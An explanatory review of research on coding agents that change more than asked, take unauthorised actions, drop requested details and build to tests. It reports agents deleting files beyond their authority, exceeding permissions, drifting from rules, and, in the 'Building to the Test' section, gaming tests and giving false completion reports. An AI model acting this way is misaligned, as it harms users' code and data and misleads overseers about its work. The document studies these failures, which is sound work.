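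OpenAI is stricter about limits that the user has agreed to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which the model has to book a business trip to London. It first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and it must not exceed either, even if doing so would serve the user. A vague instruction doesn't remove the limits on how the model may act. If a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, the model may not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exemption. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

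These examples don't apply directly to coding. A budget of $4,000 is a number, so anyone can tell when the model has exceeded it. "A one-page website" is also a limit, but the agent has to recognise it as one. Mowshowitz similarly objects that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

One part of the new guidance could encourage unrequested additions. By Mowshowitz's account, when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all its bases if possible. In a chat, that may mean adding a paragraph for the second meaning. In a coding task, an agent that covers every reading of the bakery's note has to build the three pages. But under the same guidance, the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. The newsletter form fits that description fairly well, so the agent should have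 offered it before building it.

As Mowshowitz explains, OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override its principle on side effects, which they couldn't do before. The principle is that models should disclose irreversible actions and keep disruption small. The change probably makes little difference to someone like the bakery owner, who would have no reason to override a rule they had never heard of.

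Neither document records what the models actually do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude won't always live up to their document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's concession that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. The two companies' norms do, though, lead to much the same result for the bakery's extra pages. The agent should have left them out because the owner asked for a "one-page website", and if it still had doubts, it should have asked the owner or at least disclosed its guess.

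## Why agents change more than the task requires

A request to fix one bug leaves little to interpret, but agents often rewrite the code around the bug, add checks that nobody asked for, or edit code that already works. Changing more of the existing code than a correct solution needs is called over-editing.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Models may default to writing robust code, whatever the task. Their training may reward them for passing tests regardless of how much they change. Harnesses may also give them broader tools and permissions than a small task needs.

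### One wrong line and 60 new ones

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested models on broken code for which they already knew the smallest repair. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests and correct solutions, and put one or two small bugs into each solution, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or shifting an index by one. They kept a problem only if the tests failed on the altered code.

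Undoing the inserted bug always repairs the function. This changes a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket) in half of the problems and never changes more than two lines.

One function had an off-by-one error in a boundary, and correcting that line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 passed the same tests by deleting five lines and inserting 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Some of the new checks might help with inputs that the tests don't cover, but a developer who wanted a bug fixed now has 60 lines to review.

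The bug alone doesn't explain why a model makes extra changes. Zhu and colleagues gave the same buggy function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models didn't always make smaller changes than the ones they replaced.

### Measuring the excess

Some bugs need larger repairs than others, so the size of a patch doesn't show how much of it was unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the size of the known repair, which they call the gold repair:

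excess = d(model, buggy) − d(gold, buggy)

Here d is the distance between two versions of a function. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count.

If the buggy function has 50 tokens and the gold repair replaces one of them, the repair's distance from the buggy version is 1/50, or 0.02. If the model replaces 15 tokens instead, its distance is 15/50, or 0.30. The model's excess is the difference between the two, 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

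The distance d rises more slowly when a model inserts code, because the function also gets longer. If the model kept all 50 tokens and inserted 50 more, d would be 50/100, or 0.50. If it inserted 150 instead, d would be 150/200, or 0.75. The distance can never exceed 1, however many tokens the model adds.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much cognitive complexity each repair added, using a score that rises with extra branches and nesting. They applied both measures only to repairs that passed the tests, because a model that changed nothing would otherwise look very faithful.

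The excess score matches developers' judgments well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. When a majority preferred one repair, the score matched their choice in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time.

A repair can have a high excess score without containing unnecessary edits. One annotator checked 100 high-scoring repairs and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes that took a different approach, and 4 were unclear.

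### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the extra changes in 530 passing repairs, each with an excess of at least 0.5, from five leading models. A repair could have several labels. The models added broad checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of the repairs and reworked how the function handled its data in 63.2%. In 34.7%, they changed the function's outputs or side effects, which could break other code that relies on them. They added features such as plots or extra reporting in 23.6%.

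These are the extreme cases, about 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs by those models. Almost a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the gold repair.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models behave as if the user had asked for robust code, when the task was to repair the existing function. The wording of the study's request may have encouraged this, because it ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could take "complete" to mean that the function was unfinished.

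### Asking the model to keep the original code

Zhu and colleagues then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the same request. They compared the two versions in 50 settings, where each setting was a particular model with or without extended reasoning.

The mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. Repairs also added 26.6% less complexity. Pass@1, the share of functions that a model repairs at the first attempt, rose by 2.3 percentage points, possibly because a model can't break code it doesn't change.

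GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort improved from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small repairs, barely changed. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the prompts.

So the models can make smaller repairs, and a short instruction makes them do so more often. Even with the instruction, an excess of 0.131 means about six or seven tokens of unnecessary change in a 50-token function.

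### Reasoning, model size and type of bug

More capable models don't reliably edit less. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort repaired 82.3% of the functions under the ordinary request, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Opus 4.7.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, had mixed effects. Under the ordinary request, it slightly reduced the excess for most models compared but made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the preservation instruction, it made repairs smaller for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but larger for DeepSeek V3.2.

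Model size also had an uneven effect. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family generally repaired more functions, but under the ordinary request, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Bugs in list operations and conditions led to the largest rewrites. The mean excess was 0.210 for comparison operators, 0.244 for list indexing, and 0.353 for slice bounds, which determine where a section of a list starts and ends. The slice figure was the highest, but it may depend heavily on a few functions because only three of the 400 problems contain a slice bug. Models repaired 87.4% of the slice bugs, so difficulty doesn't explain the rewrites. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a bug in a list operation or condition can look like a sign of a deeper fault, such as a missing check.

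### Training a model to edit less

An instruction to preserve existing code works only when someone includes it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to train this preference into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 4,141 broken functions. They tested the trained model on the types of bug it had seen in training and on 20 new types.

The study compared four training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to copy the gold repairs. In a variant of SFT, it learned to copy the smallest passing repairs from its own attempts. In preference training, it learned to favour its smallest passing repair over its largest. In reinforcement learning, it wrote repairs and received a score for each.

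| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on gold repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| SFT on the model's own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to copy gold repairs had apparently learned to reverse particular types of bug, and it failed on more than half of the new ones. It made very few unnecessary changes, but these were measured only in the repairs that passed. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, also fell by almost half.

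The model that copied its own repairs did much better on new bugs, so copying alone can't be the reason. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that SFT can overfit narrow, artificial data while reinforcement learning preserves general skill, and their results fit that account. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so it may keep more of its existing repair skills and learn mainly which of its repairs to prefer.

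The scoring rule gives a failed repair −0.2 and a passing repair 0.1 minus its excess. The 15-token rewrite in the worked example would score 0.1 − 0.28 = −0.18, barely better than a failure. A passing repair with an excess above 0.30 scores worse than a failed one.

When the researchers rewarded repairs only for passing, regardless of size, the excess on new bugs was 0.189 instead of 0.050. This is direct evidence, though from one small model, that a reward can determine how much a model edits. The reduction also carried over to real Java bugs, where training cut the excess from 0.114 to 0.060. The model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

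### Over-editing in whole projects

The functions in these tests average about ten lines, and the model returns a new version of each. A coding agent works in a whole project and can edit any file, so its extra changes may be quite different from those in the tests.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Most of the patches solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The other 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, which are longer and involve building features.

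The researchers split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did the same with the patches human developers had written for these tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many excluding test files. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21%, and documentation 13%. A reviewer may well want the tests, which caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the code. On DeepSWE, however, 58% of the extra edits were code.

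In an average SWE-bench Verified patch, 11% of the agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developer's. The agents' 2.3-point advantage became a 4.5-point disadvantage when Goel and colleagues used a stricter test that also compared how the code behaved. That test uses the developer's patch as a reference, which probably favours developers, so the study doesn't show whether agents write more unneeded code than people do.

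It does show that the unneeded code changed what the program does in 89% of the blocks that the researchers checked, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs. Such code resembles the defensive checks that Zhu and colleagues found in single functions.

Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the step in which the agent wrote it. Before the main experiment, they registered the hypothesis that much of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, but only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from debugging steps. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while building the fix. Most were already in place when the agent's own tests first passed, so stopping the agent then would have helped little.

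The number of unneeded blocks also varied between models in the same harness. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Gemini left an average of 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, while Sonnet left 0.34.

### Bugs with a fix already in place

If a developer has already fixed a bug, an agent given the old report should leave the code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark built from such cases. The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each project and gave the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests or documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a failure.

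Across five models, the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

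Telling the agent to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instruction also made clear that it could leave the code unchanged. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs under either of the last two instructions. Without explicit permission to change nothing, it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% it edited the code despite recognising that the bug was gone.

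Agents failed to check more often when they had only the bug report. They recognised the existing fix in about a quarter of the runs with needless edits. They looked at the project's history in 31.4% of those runs, compared with 63.8% of the runs in which they left the code alone. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

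Telling agents that they could leave the code unchanged prevented the most needless edits, but it also led them to skip necessary repairs more often. In 150 other tasks, the researchers applied a faulty or partial fix, so the agent still had work to do. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the agents were told that they could leave the code unchanged, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

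Gloaguen and colleagues attribute agents' tendency to edit to reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. This is plausible, because a model that never sees a task with nothing to fix is never rewarded for leaving the code unchanged. But they tested only models that were already trained, so this explanation is an inference.

### Changes outside the requested code

Agents can also affect files and settings that have little to do with the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small jobs with clear limits, such as writing one function, moving a function to another file, deleting a file or running some code. The benchmark contains about 7,400 tasks from 115 projects.

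They scored each run on 11 measures. Several measure whether the agent overstepped the task, such as by changing surrounding code, altering a function's inputs, creating or deleting files without a request, editing unrelated files, or changing the computing environment (for instance, by installing a package). Others cover invalid code, reading the wrong files, wasted computing power and failure to do the task, so the average of all 11 is not a rate of over-editing.

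The rates differed greatly between harnesses, even with the same model.

| Harness and model | Changed a function's description while writing its code | Left an unrequested file when running or testing code | Changed the environment needlessly when running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents with GPT-5 | 50.5% | 41.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 59.3% | 21.0% | 16.5% |
| Agno with GPT-5 | 31.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
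| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 79.0% | 28.0% |

A low rate isn't always a good sign. Agno left few extra files, but it also failed 98% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Many of the files in the last row were probably test scripts. Some of these may be reasonable, since the agents could create a separate test setup when they needed one.

According to the paper's abstract, agents misread the files a task depends on in up to 98.5% of cases. The abstract gives OpenHands and smolagents as examples of the agents tested, but the 98.5% comes from Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For changes to user input, the abstract gives 50.5%, but the highest rate in the results is 59.33%. Both rates come from tasks in which the agent had to write a function's code, so they count only changes to the written description above that code. The abstract's 53% for changes to the environment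 matches the result for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all date from 2025, so current models may have quite different rates.

Do and colleagues first tried to reduce these faults with written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before editing. The average fault rate hardly changed, rising from 12.77% to 13.02% in smolagents and falling from 18.19% to 17.04% in OpenHands.

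The CODE-KIT system combines rules with special tools. One tool can change only the body of a single function, so the agent can't accidentally rewrite the rest of the file with it. A separate model chooses which rules and tools the agent receives for each task, because agents sometimes picked the wrong tool when they had all of them.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT cut the average fault rate by 52% in smolagents, to 6.11%, and by 32% in OpenHands, to 12.31%. With a smaller Qwen model, it cut the rate by 12% in smolagents and 32.3% in OpenHands. Part of the improvement came from agents reading the right files rather than from less over-editing. But in smolagents with Gemini, unwanted changes to functions also fell, from 11.94% to 0.33%, and unrequested files fell from 6.67% to 0.33%.

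OpenHands' rate of unwanted function changes fell less, from 16.89% to 10.66%. Its agents still had the original file editor and command line, so they could bypass the new tools. Do and colleagues argue that better prompts can't solve these problems because the agents misuse broad tools. That claim seems too strong, at least for small repairs, where the preservation instruction, one short clause, reduced excess changes in every setting.

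### Actions the user didn't authorise

An agent can do more lasting damage by deleting something than by adding extra code, which is easy to remove. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code was asked to tidy a folder of five files and deleted them all. Two were junk, but another held the only copy of a company's live passwords.

The OverEager-Gen benchmark consists of harmless requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its authority. Software records the agent's commands and file changes, and fixed rules determine whether any of them exceeded that authority.

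One experiment used 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code running GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, the rate of unauthorised actions rose from 0.0% with that block to 17.1% (13 of the 76 tasks) without it. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The size of this effect depends on the tasks. When Qu and colleagues used a larger set of tasks and also varied the files, the style of the request and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Stating the scope explicitly probably helps, but 17.1 points is too high an estimate for a typical task.

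The harness made a larger difference. On 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues say the rate in OpenHands is low because it asks before it continues. They tested Claude Code with its permission checks off, so the 27.7% rate doesn't apply to sessions in which a user approves each action.

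Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, searched for such failures more actively. After each batch of runs, their software favoured the kinds of task that had produced the most failures for that combination of harness and model. It also added small pressures to the requests or files. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because the search was designed to provoke this behaviour.

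One comparison tested four harnesses with five models in every combination. The choice of harness accounted for 56.1% of the variation that the statistical analysis explained, the choice of model for 20.8%, and particular pairings of the two for the remaining 23.1%.

However, the ranking of harnesses differs between the studies. OpenHands had the lowest rates in OverEager-Gen but the highest average in SNARE, at 36.16%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in OverEager-Gen and 42.8% in SNARE. One likely reason is that SNARE also counts any unrequested file the agent adds or deletes, even if the user would have accepted the change. The tasks and some technical settings differed too. Permissions can't be the whole explanation, because if asking permission were enough to keep an agent within its limits, OpenHands should have done better in both studies.

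### Habit, rewards or harness

Models can over-edit without a harness. Zhu and colleagues sent each function straight to a model for a single answer, with no file tools or permission rules, and GPT-5.4 still added 60 lines. Goel and colleagues found large differences between models in the same harness. The harness matters more for stray files, deletions and changes to the environment, which all require tools. CODE-KIT offers better evidence of this than the comparisons between harnesses, because the researchers changed the tools and rules but kept the same agent and model.

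Experiments on small repairs give good support to the idea that models aim for a robust solution by default. Adding a few words to the instructions led the same models to make smaller changes to the same functions, and agents left working code alone more often when they were allowed to do nothing. In both cases, the instruction changed what counted as a good result. Instructions can therefore change the default, but calling it a "habit" doesn't explain where it came from.

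Training is a likely source of unrequested changes. The experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that rewarding only correct code can leave a model making large edits, and that a different reward can reduce them. It doesn't show that rewards had this effect on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Testing that would require two versions of a leading model that differ only in their rewards, which outside researchers can't easily produce. Training and harness design could also act together if training inclines a model to do more and the harness determines how much it can change.

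These findings apply less directly to new software. An agent building the bakery site has no original code to preserve, and nobody can define a single smallest correct version of a website. Zhu and colleagues exclude such tasks. DeepSWE is closer because its tasks involve building features, and most of the extra edits there were code. But a block of code that the tests don't need may still be something the user wanted.

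## How requested details get lost

A bakery owner asked a coding agent for menu cards that fade in on scroll, but on the finished site all the cards are visible as soon as the page loads. The agent may have left the effect out of its plan, overlooked it among the other instructions, or lost track of it over a long session. It may also have skipped the effect because no check covered it.

The finished site looks the same in all these cases. A session log can show whether the plan mentioned the fade-in, but not why the model left it out. Experiments that vary one cause at a time are more informative, though many test language models on much simpler tasks than building a website.

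### Missing from the plan

A plan tends to be shorter than the brief it comes from. Suppose the agent writes "navigation bar, menu grid, opening hours, email link" and means to handle the fade-in as part of the menu grid. It builds the grid, marks that item as done and moves on. The model sees the plan again in every round, but the plan doesn't mention the fade-in. The brief is still in the record, but the agent would have to compare it with the plan to notice the omission.

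Experiments with puzzles suggest that models leave out more steps as a task gets longer. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, described mazes to models in words and asked for the list of actions that leads to the goal. Some doors are locked, so the model first has to fetch a key. They scored the answers in two ways:

precision = correct actions in the answer ÷ all actions in the answer

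recall = correct actions in the answer ÷ all actions in the solution

If the solution has 40 actions and the model lists 20, of which 19 are correct, its precision is 95% but its recall is only 47.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, generally maintained high precision as the solutions got longer, but its recall fell steeply. It rarely invented rooms or facts, but it left out necessary steps.

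Success on the whole maze fell roughly exponentially with the number of actions, L:

success rate = e^(−L/L₀)

Here L₀ is the length at which a model's success rate falls to about 37%. It was 85.7 actions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the main comparison. By this formula, Gemini would solve about 79% of mazes that need 20 actions and 31% of those that need 100. Gemini's success rate also fell from over 70% to about 20% when the description contained as many distracting facts as useful ones.

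seqBench doesn't test coding agents, and most of its models date from 2025 or earlier. A maze also differs from a website in an important way. A model that forgets a key gets stuck at the next locked door, but nothing else on the bakery site depends on the fade-in, so leaving it out causes no later failure. And the bakery agent built four things that nobody requested, so seqBench's high precision doesn't match its behaviour.

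### Crowded out by other instructions

The fade-in is one of ten requirements in the brief, but the model also receives the harness's instructions, the tool definitions and any context file. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report that includes a list of given words and counts how many of them appear. The list grows from 10 words to 500. At 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them.

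*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this and later work. On IFScale's longest lists, most errors were omitted words. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Words near the end of a list were more likely to be left out, especially in lists of 150 to 200 words.

Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026 by Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. Arize first retested three of the original models and got similar results. Current models could include all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% at 5,000. This is a company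 blog post, not a peer-reviewed study, but the improvement is too large for small errors in the method to explain.

So the number of instructions probably didn't cause the agent to leave out the fade-in. However, including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow, while the fade-in requires the agent to hide each card, detect when it scrolls into view and then reveal it gradually. Neither IFScale nor the rerun tests coding agents, and Arize acknowledges that its result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long list.

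When instructions are more varied, models struggle with far fewer of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues) gave models up to ten instructions at once. By Kutomanov's account, the share of answers that followed all of them fell steadily as the number rose. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used between 10 and 160 rules, and Kutomanov reports that with 80 rules, practically no answer from any of the five models followed them all. He also describes AgentIF, a benchmark built from the system prompts and user requests of real agent applications. Even the best model fully met fewer than 30% of these long instructions.

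These tests count an answer as a success only if it follows every instruction, which is much stricter than counting the share of words included. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten briefs like the bakery's would therefore lose at least one detail.

Conflicts between instructions may matter as much as their number. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested models with up to ten instructions and found that tension between them was an important reason for the decline. In the bakery project, a context file might tell the agent to avoid JavaScript, the programming language that websites commonly use for effects like the fade-in. The agent could then drop the fade-in to obey that rule. If it told the owner, the owner could decide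 whether the fade-in or the rule mattered more.

Working on a problem can also make a model less likely to follow instructions. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving other problems, such as arithmetic. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements that the model had to meet at the end of its answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Agents might similarly miss requested animations if they leave them until last, but the experiment didn't test this.

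### Fading over many turns

A detail can also get lost after the agent has started work. The owner might send the brief, then spend an hour discussing colours and photographs before the agent builds the menu. Few of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected involved context loss, but developers could complain only about losses they noticed.

In tests with long conversations, models lose track of earlier instructions. In one test from 2024 that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images over 20 turns while the user gradually added rules about the form of the answers. The share of rules they followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered across the conversation. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark with 50-turn conversations,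 accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single instruction and by more than 38% with several at once. Neither test involved coding.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), "omission constraints" are prohibitions, so an agent breaks one by adding something unwanted. The title is therefore easy to misread as a claim about lost details.

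| Gamage's term | What the rule requires | Example | What breaking it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission constraint | Leave something out | Never use bullet points | Something unwanted appears |
| Commission constraint | Include something | Put the incident number in every response | Something required is missing |

The experiment put 12 models through a scripted conversation about a faulty web application. Early on, each model read a file with five prohibitions and three requirements, all about formatting. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number in every response. Of the other three models with detailed results, two showed a similar difference, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules.

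In the bakery example, this result would predict more additions over time, not more omissions. If the owner had said "no newsletter form", the agent might have been more likely to build one late in a long session, but it should still have included a requested fade-in.

There are good reasons not to rely on that prediction, though. The incident number had to appear in every response, so each response gave the model another example to copy. The agent builds the fade-in only once, so it would have no earlier example to copy. Mittal's experiment also showed the opposite pattern, with prohibitions holding up better than some requirements. The two experiments used different kinds of load (a harder task in Mittal's, a longer conversation in Gamage's), so both results could be right.

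Gamage attributes the decay to the model spreading its attention over more text. The amount of text did predict failures, while the turn number had a negligible effect of its own. But the study didn't measure attention directly, so this explanation is an inference.

### Goal drift in coding agents

Goal drift means that an agent gradually departs from an instruction it was given at the start. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested for it in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They put one rule in an AGENTS.md file and then gave the agent 12 tasks in random order. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. They ran each experiment ten times with each of three models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

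The agents were more likely to break a rule that conflicted with security or privacy. In one experiment, the rule was to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, and the comments contained arguments for more security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run.

Another experiment, closer to a lost detail, used a rule that told the agent to write certain test passwords into the code. Saebo and colleagues counted a violation when the passwords were missing. Even without comments arguing against the rule, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the session went on. A judge model looking for deliberate violations didn't confirm these as deliberate, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. However, the models may have learned to avoid writing passwords into code because it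 is bad practice.

A fade-in doesn't conflict with security or privacy, so the strongest form of this drift probably doesn't apply to the bakery. Saebo and colleagues tested only rules related to safety and say it is unknown whether agents drift in the same way on other matters, such as readability.

### All at once or in stages

If long briefs overload agents, giving them the requirements in stages should help. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in existing software projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program first wants a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. Twelve models, all running in Claude Code, attempted each task in three ways. A task counted as complete only if every requirement worked and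 nothing that worked before had broken.

| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of what was failing | 64.1% |

Every model did better when given the requirements in stages rather than all at once. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, completed 68.9% of the tasks in stages and 59.0% with all the requirements at once.

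The 11.3-point improvement doesn't prove that the longer request overloaded the agents, because the staged runs had other advantages. Each new request gave the agent another turn to work on the project. The benchmark also left out any later request that the agent had already satisfied, so the agent could infer from each new request that something was still missing. A fairer comparison would give the agent all the requirements at once and then the same number of extra turns to review its work.

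Agents still missed things when they had little new to do. When a request contained information the agent couldn't have known earlier, the agent got the new behaviour working in its first response 77.3% of the time. Even after failures were reported, only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two rounds of corrections.

Agents also broke things that had already worked. Feng and colleagues rechecked requirements that had passed, and 11.4% of them failed a later check. Something similar could happen to the bakery's fade-in. A week after the agent builds it, the owner asks for larger photographs, and the agent rewrites the menu cards without the animation. The owner has already seen the fade-in work, so has little reason to check it again.

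These figures include faulty implementations as well as omissions, because an automated check fails in either case. FeatureLoop therefore shows that agents have trouble delivering and keeping a full set of requirements, but not how often a requirement is missing entirely.

### Skipped because nothing checks it

An agent may work hardest on whatever it can test. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written in React and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library in Angular. React and Angular are frameworks for building web interfaces, and a reusable library is code that other developers can use in their own applications.

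The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and check that it behaves like the original. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see the names of those that passed or failed, but not the test code. Six of those 12 runs included a warning to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the other six had looser instructions without that warning.

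| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with part of the library unused or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Their own tests checked individual pieces of code but never ran the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

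With the tests, the scores were almost perfect, but the library was often worse. The tests can't run on a library alone, so they run on a small demo application that is supposed to use the library to display the table. In seven of the 12 runs, the agent put at least some of the table's behaviour directly into the demo.

### The audit and the ablation

The test scores couldn't show this, so Ma and colleagues audited the code. For each run, they checked whether the demo used the library for four parts of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid. The 12 runs with access to the tests gave 48 cases. In 12 of those cases, the library contained the necessary code but the demo used its own copy. In another eight, the library had no working code for that part.

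They then confirmed the audit with an ablation, in which they replaced a piece of library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests to see what depended on it. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the demo wasn't using the library's resizing code. The same change in a Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail. None of the 12 unused parts affected the results when disabled.

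The ablation shows only that the tests never depended on the unused code, not that the code was broken. A missing part is clearly an omission, since the request asked for a library. An unused part is harder to classify, because another developer might find that it works. The extra copy in the demo is closer to an addition, so a single run can contain both an omission and an addition.

Claude also left out less central details when it had access to the tests. In all six of those runs, it omitted a file needed to publish the library and wrote no test files of its own, even when the rest of the library was in use. All three runs without access included the publishing file and 10 or 11 test files that Claude had written.

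Some of the agents' closing messages were false. One GPT-5.5 run reported that it had built the table's components, including sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed (the recorded score was 221). It had built no library, and all of its code was in a single 1,758-line file in the demo. Another run listed selection, sorting and sizing services as complete. Ma and colleagues also treat this as a false report, but the library did contain that code, so the problem is that the demo never used it.

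The result is less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. In five of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo used the library or the agent delivered a library without a demo. These five include all three Claude runs with the warning and a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never ran the tests. That GPT-5.5 agent built a real library and passed 161 of the tests, much like the runs without access. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, rather than just having them, causes the problem, but for GPT-5.5 this conclusion rests on one run.

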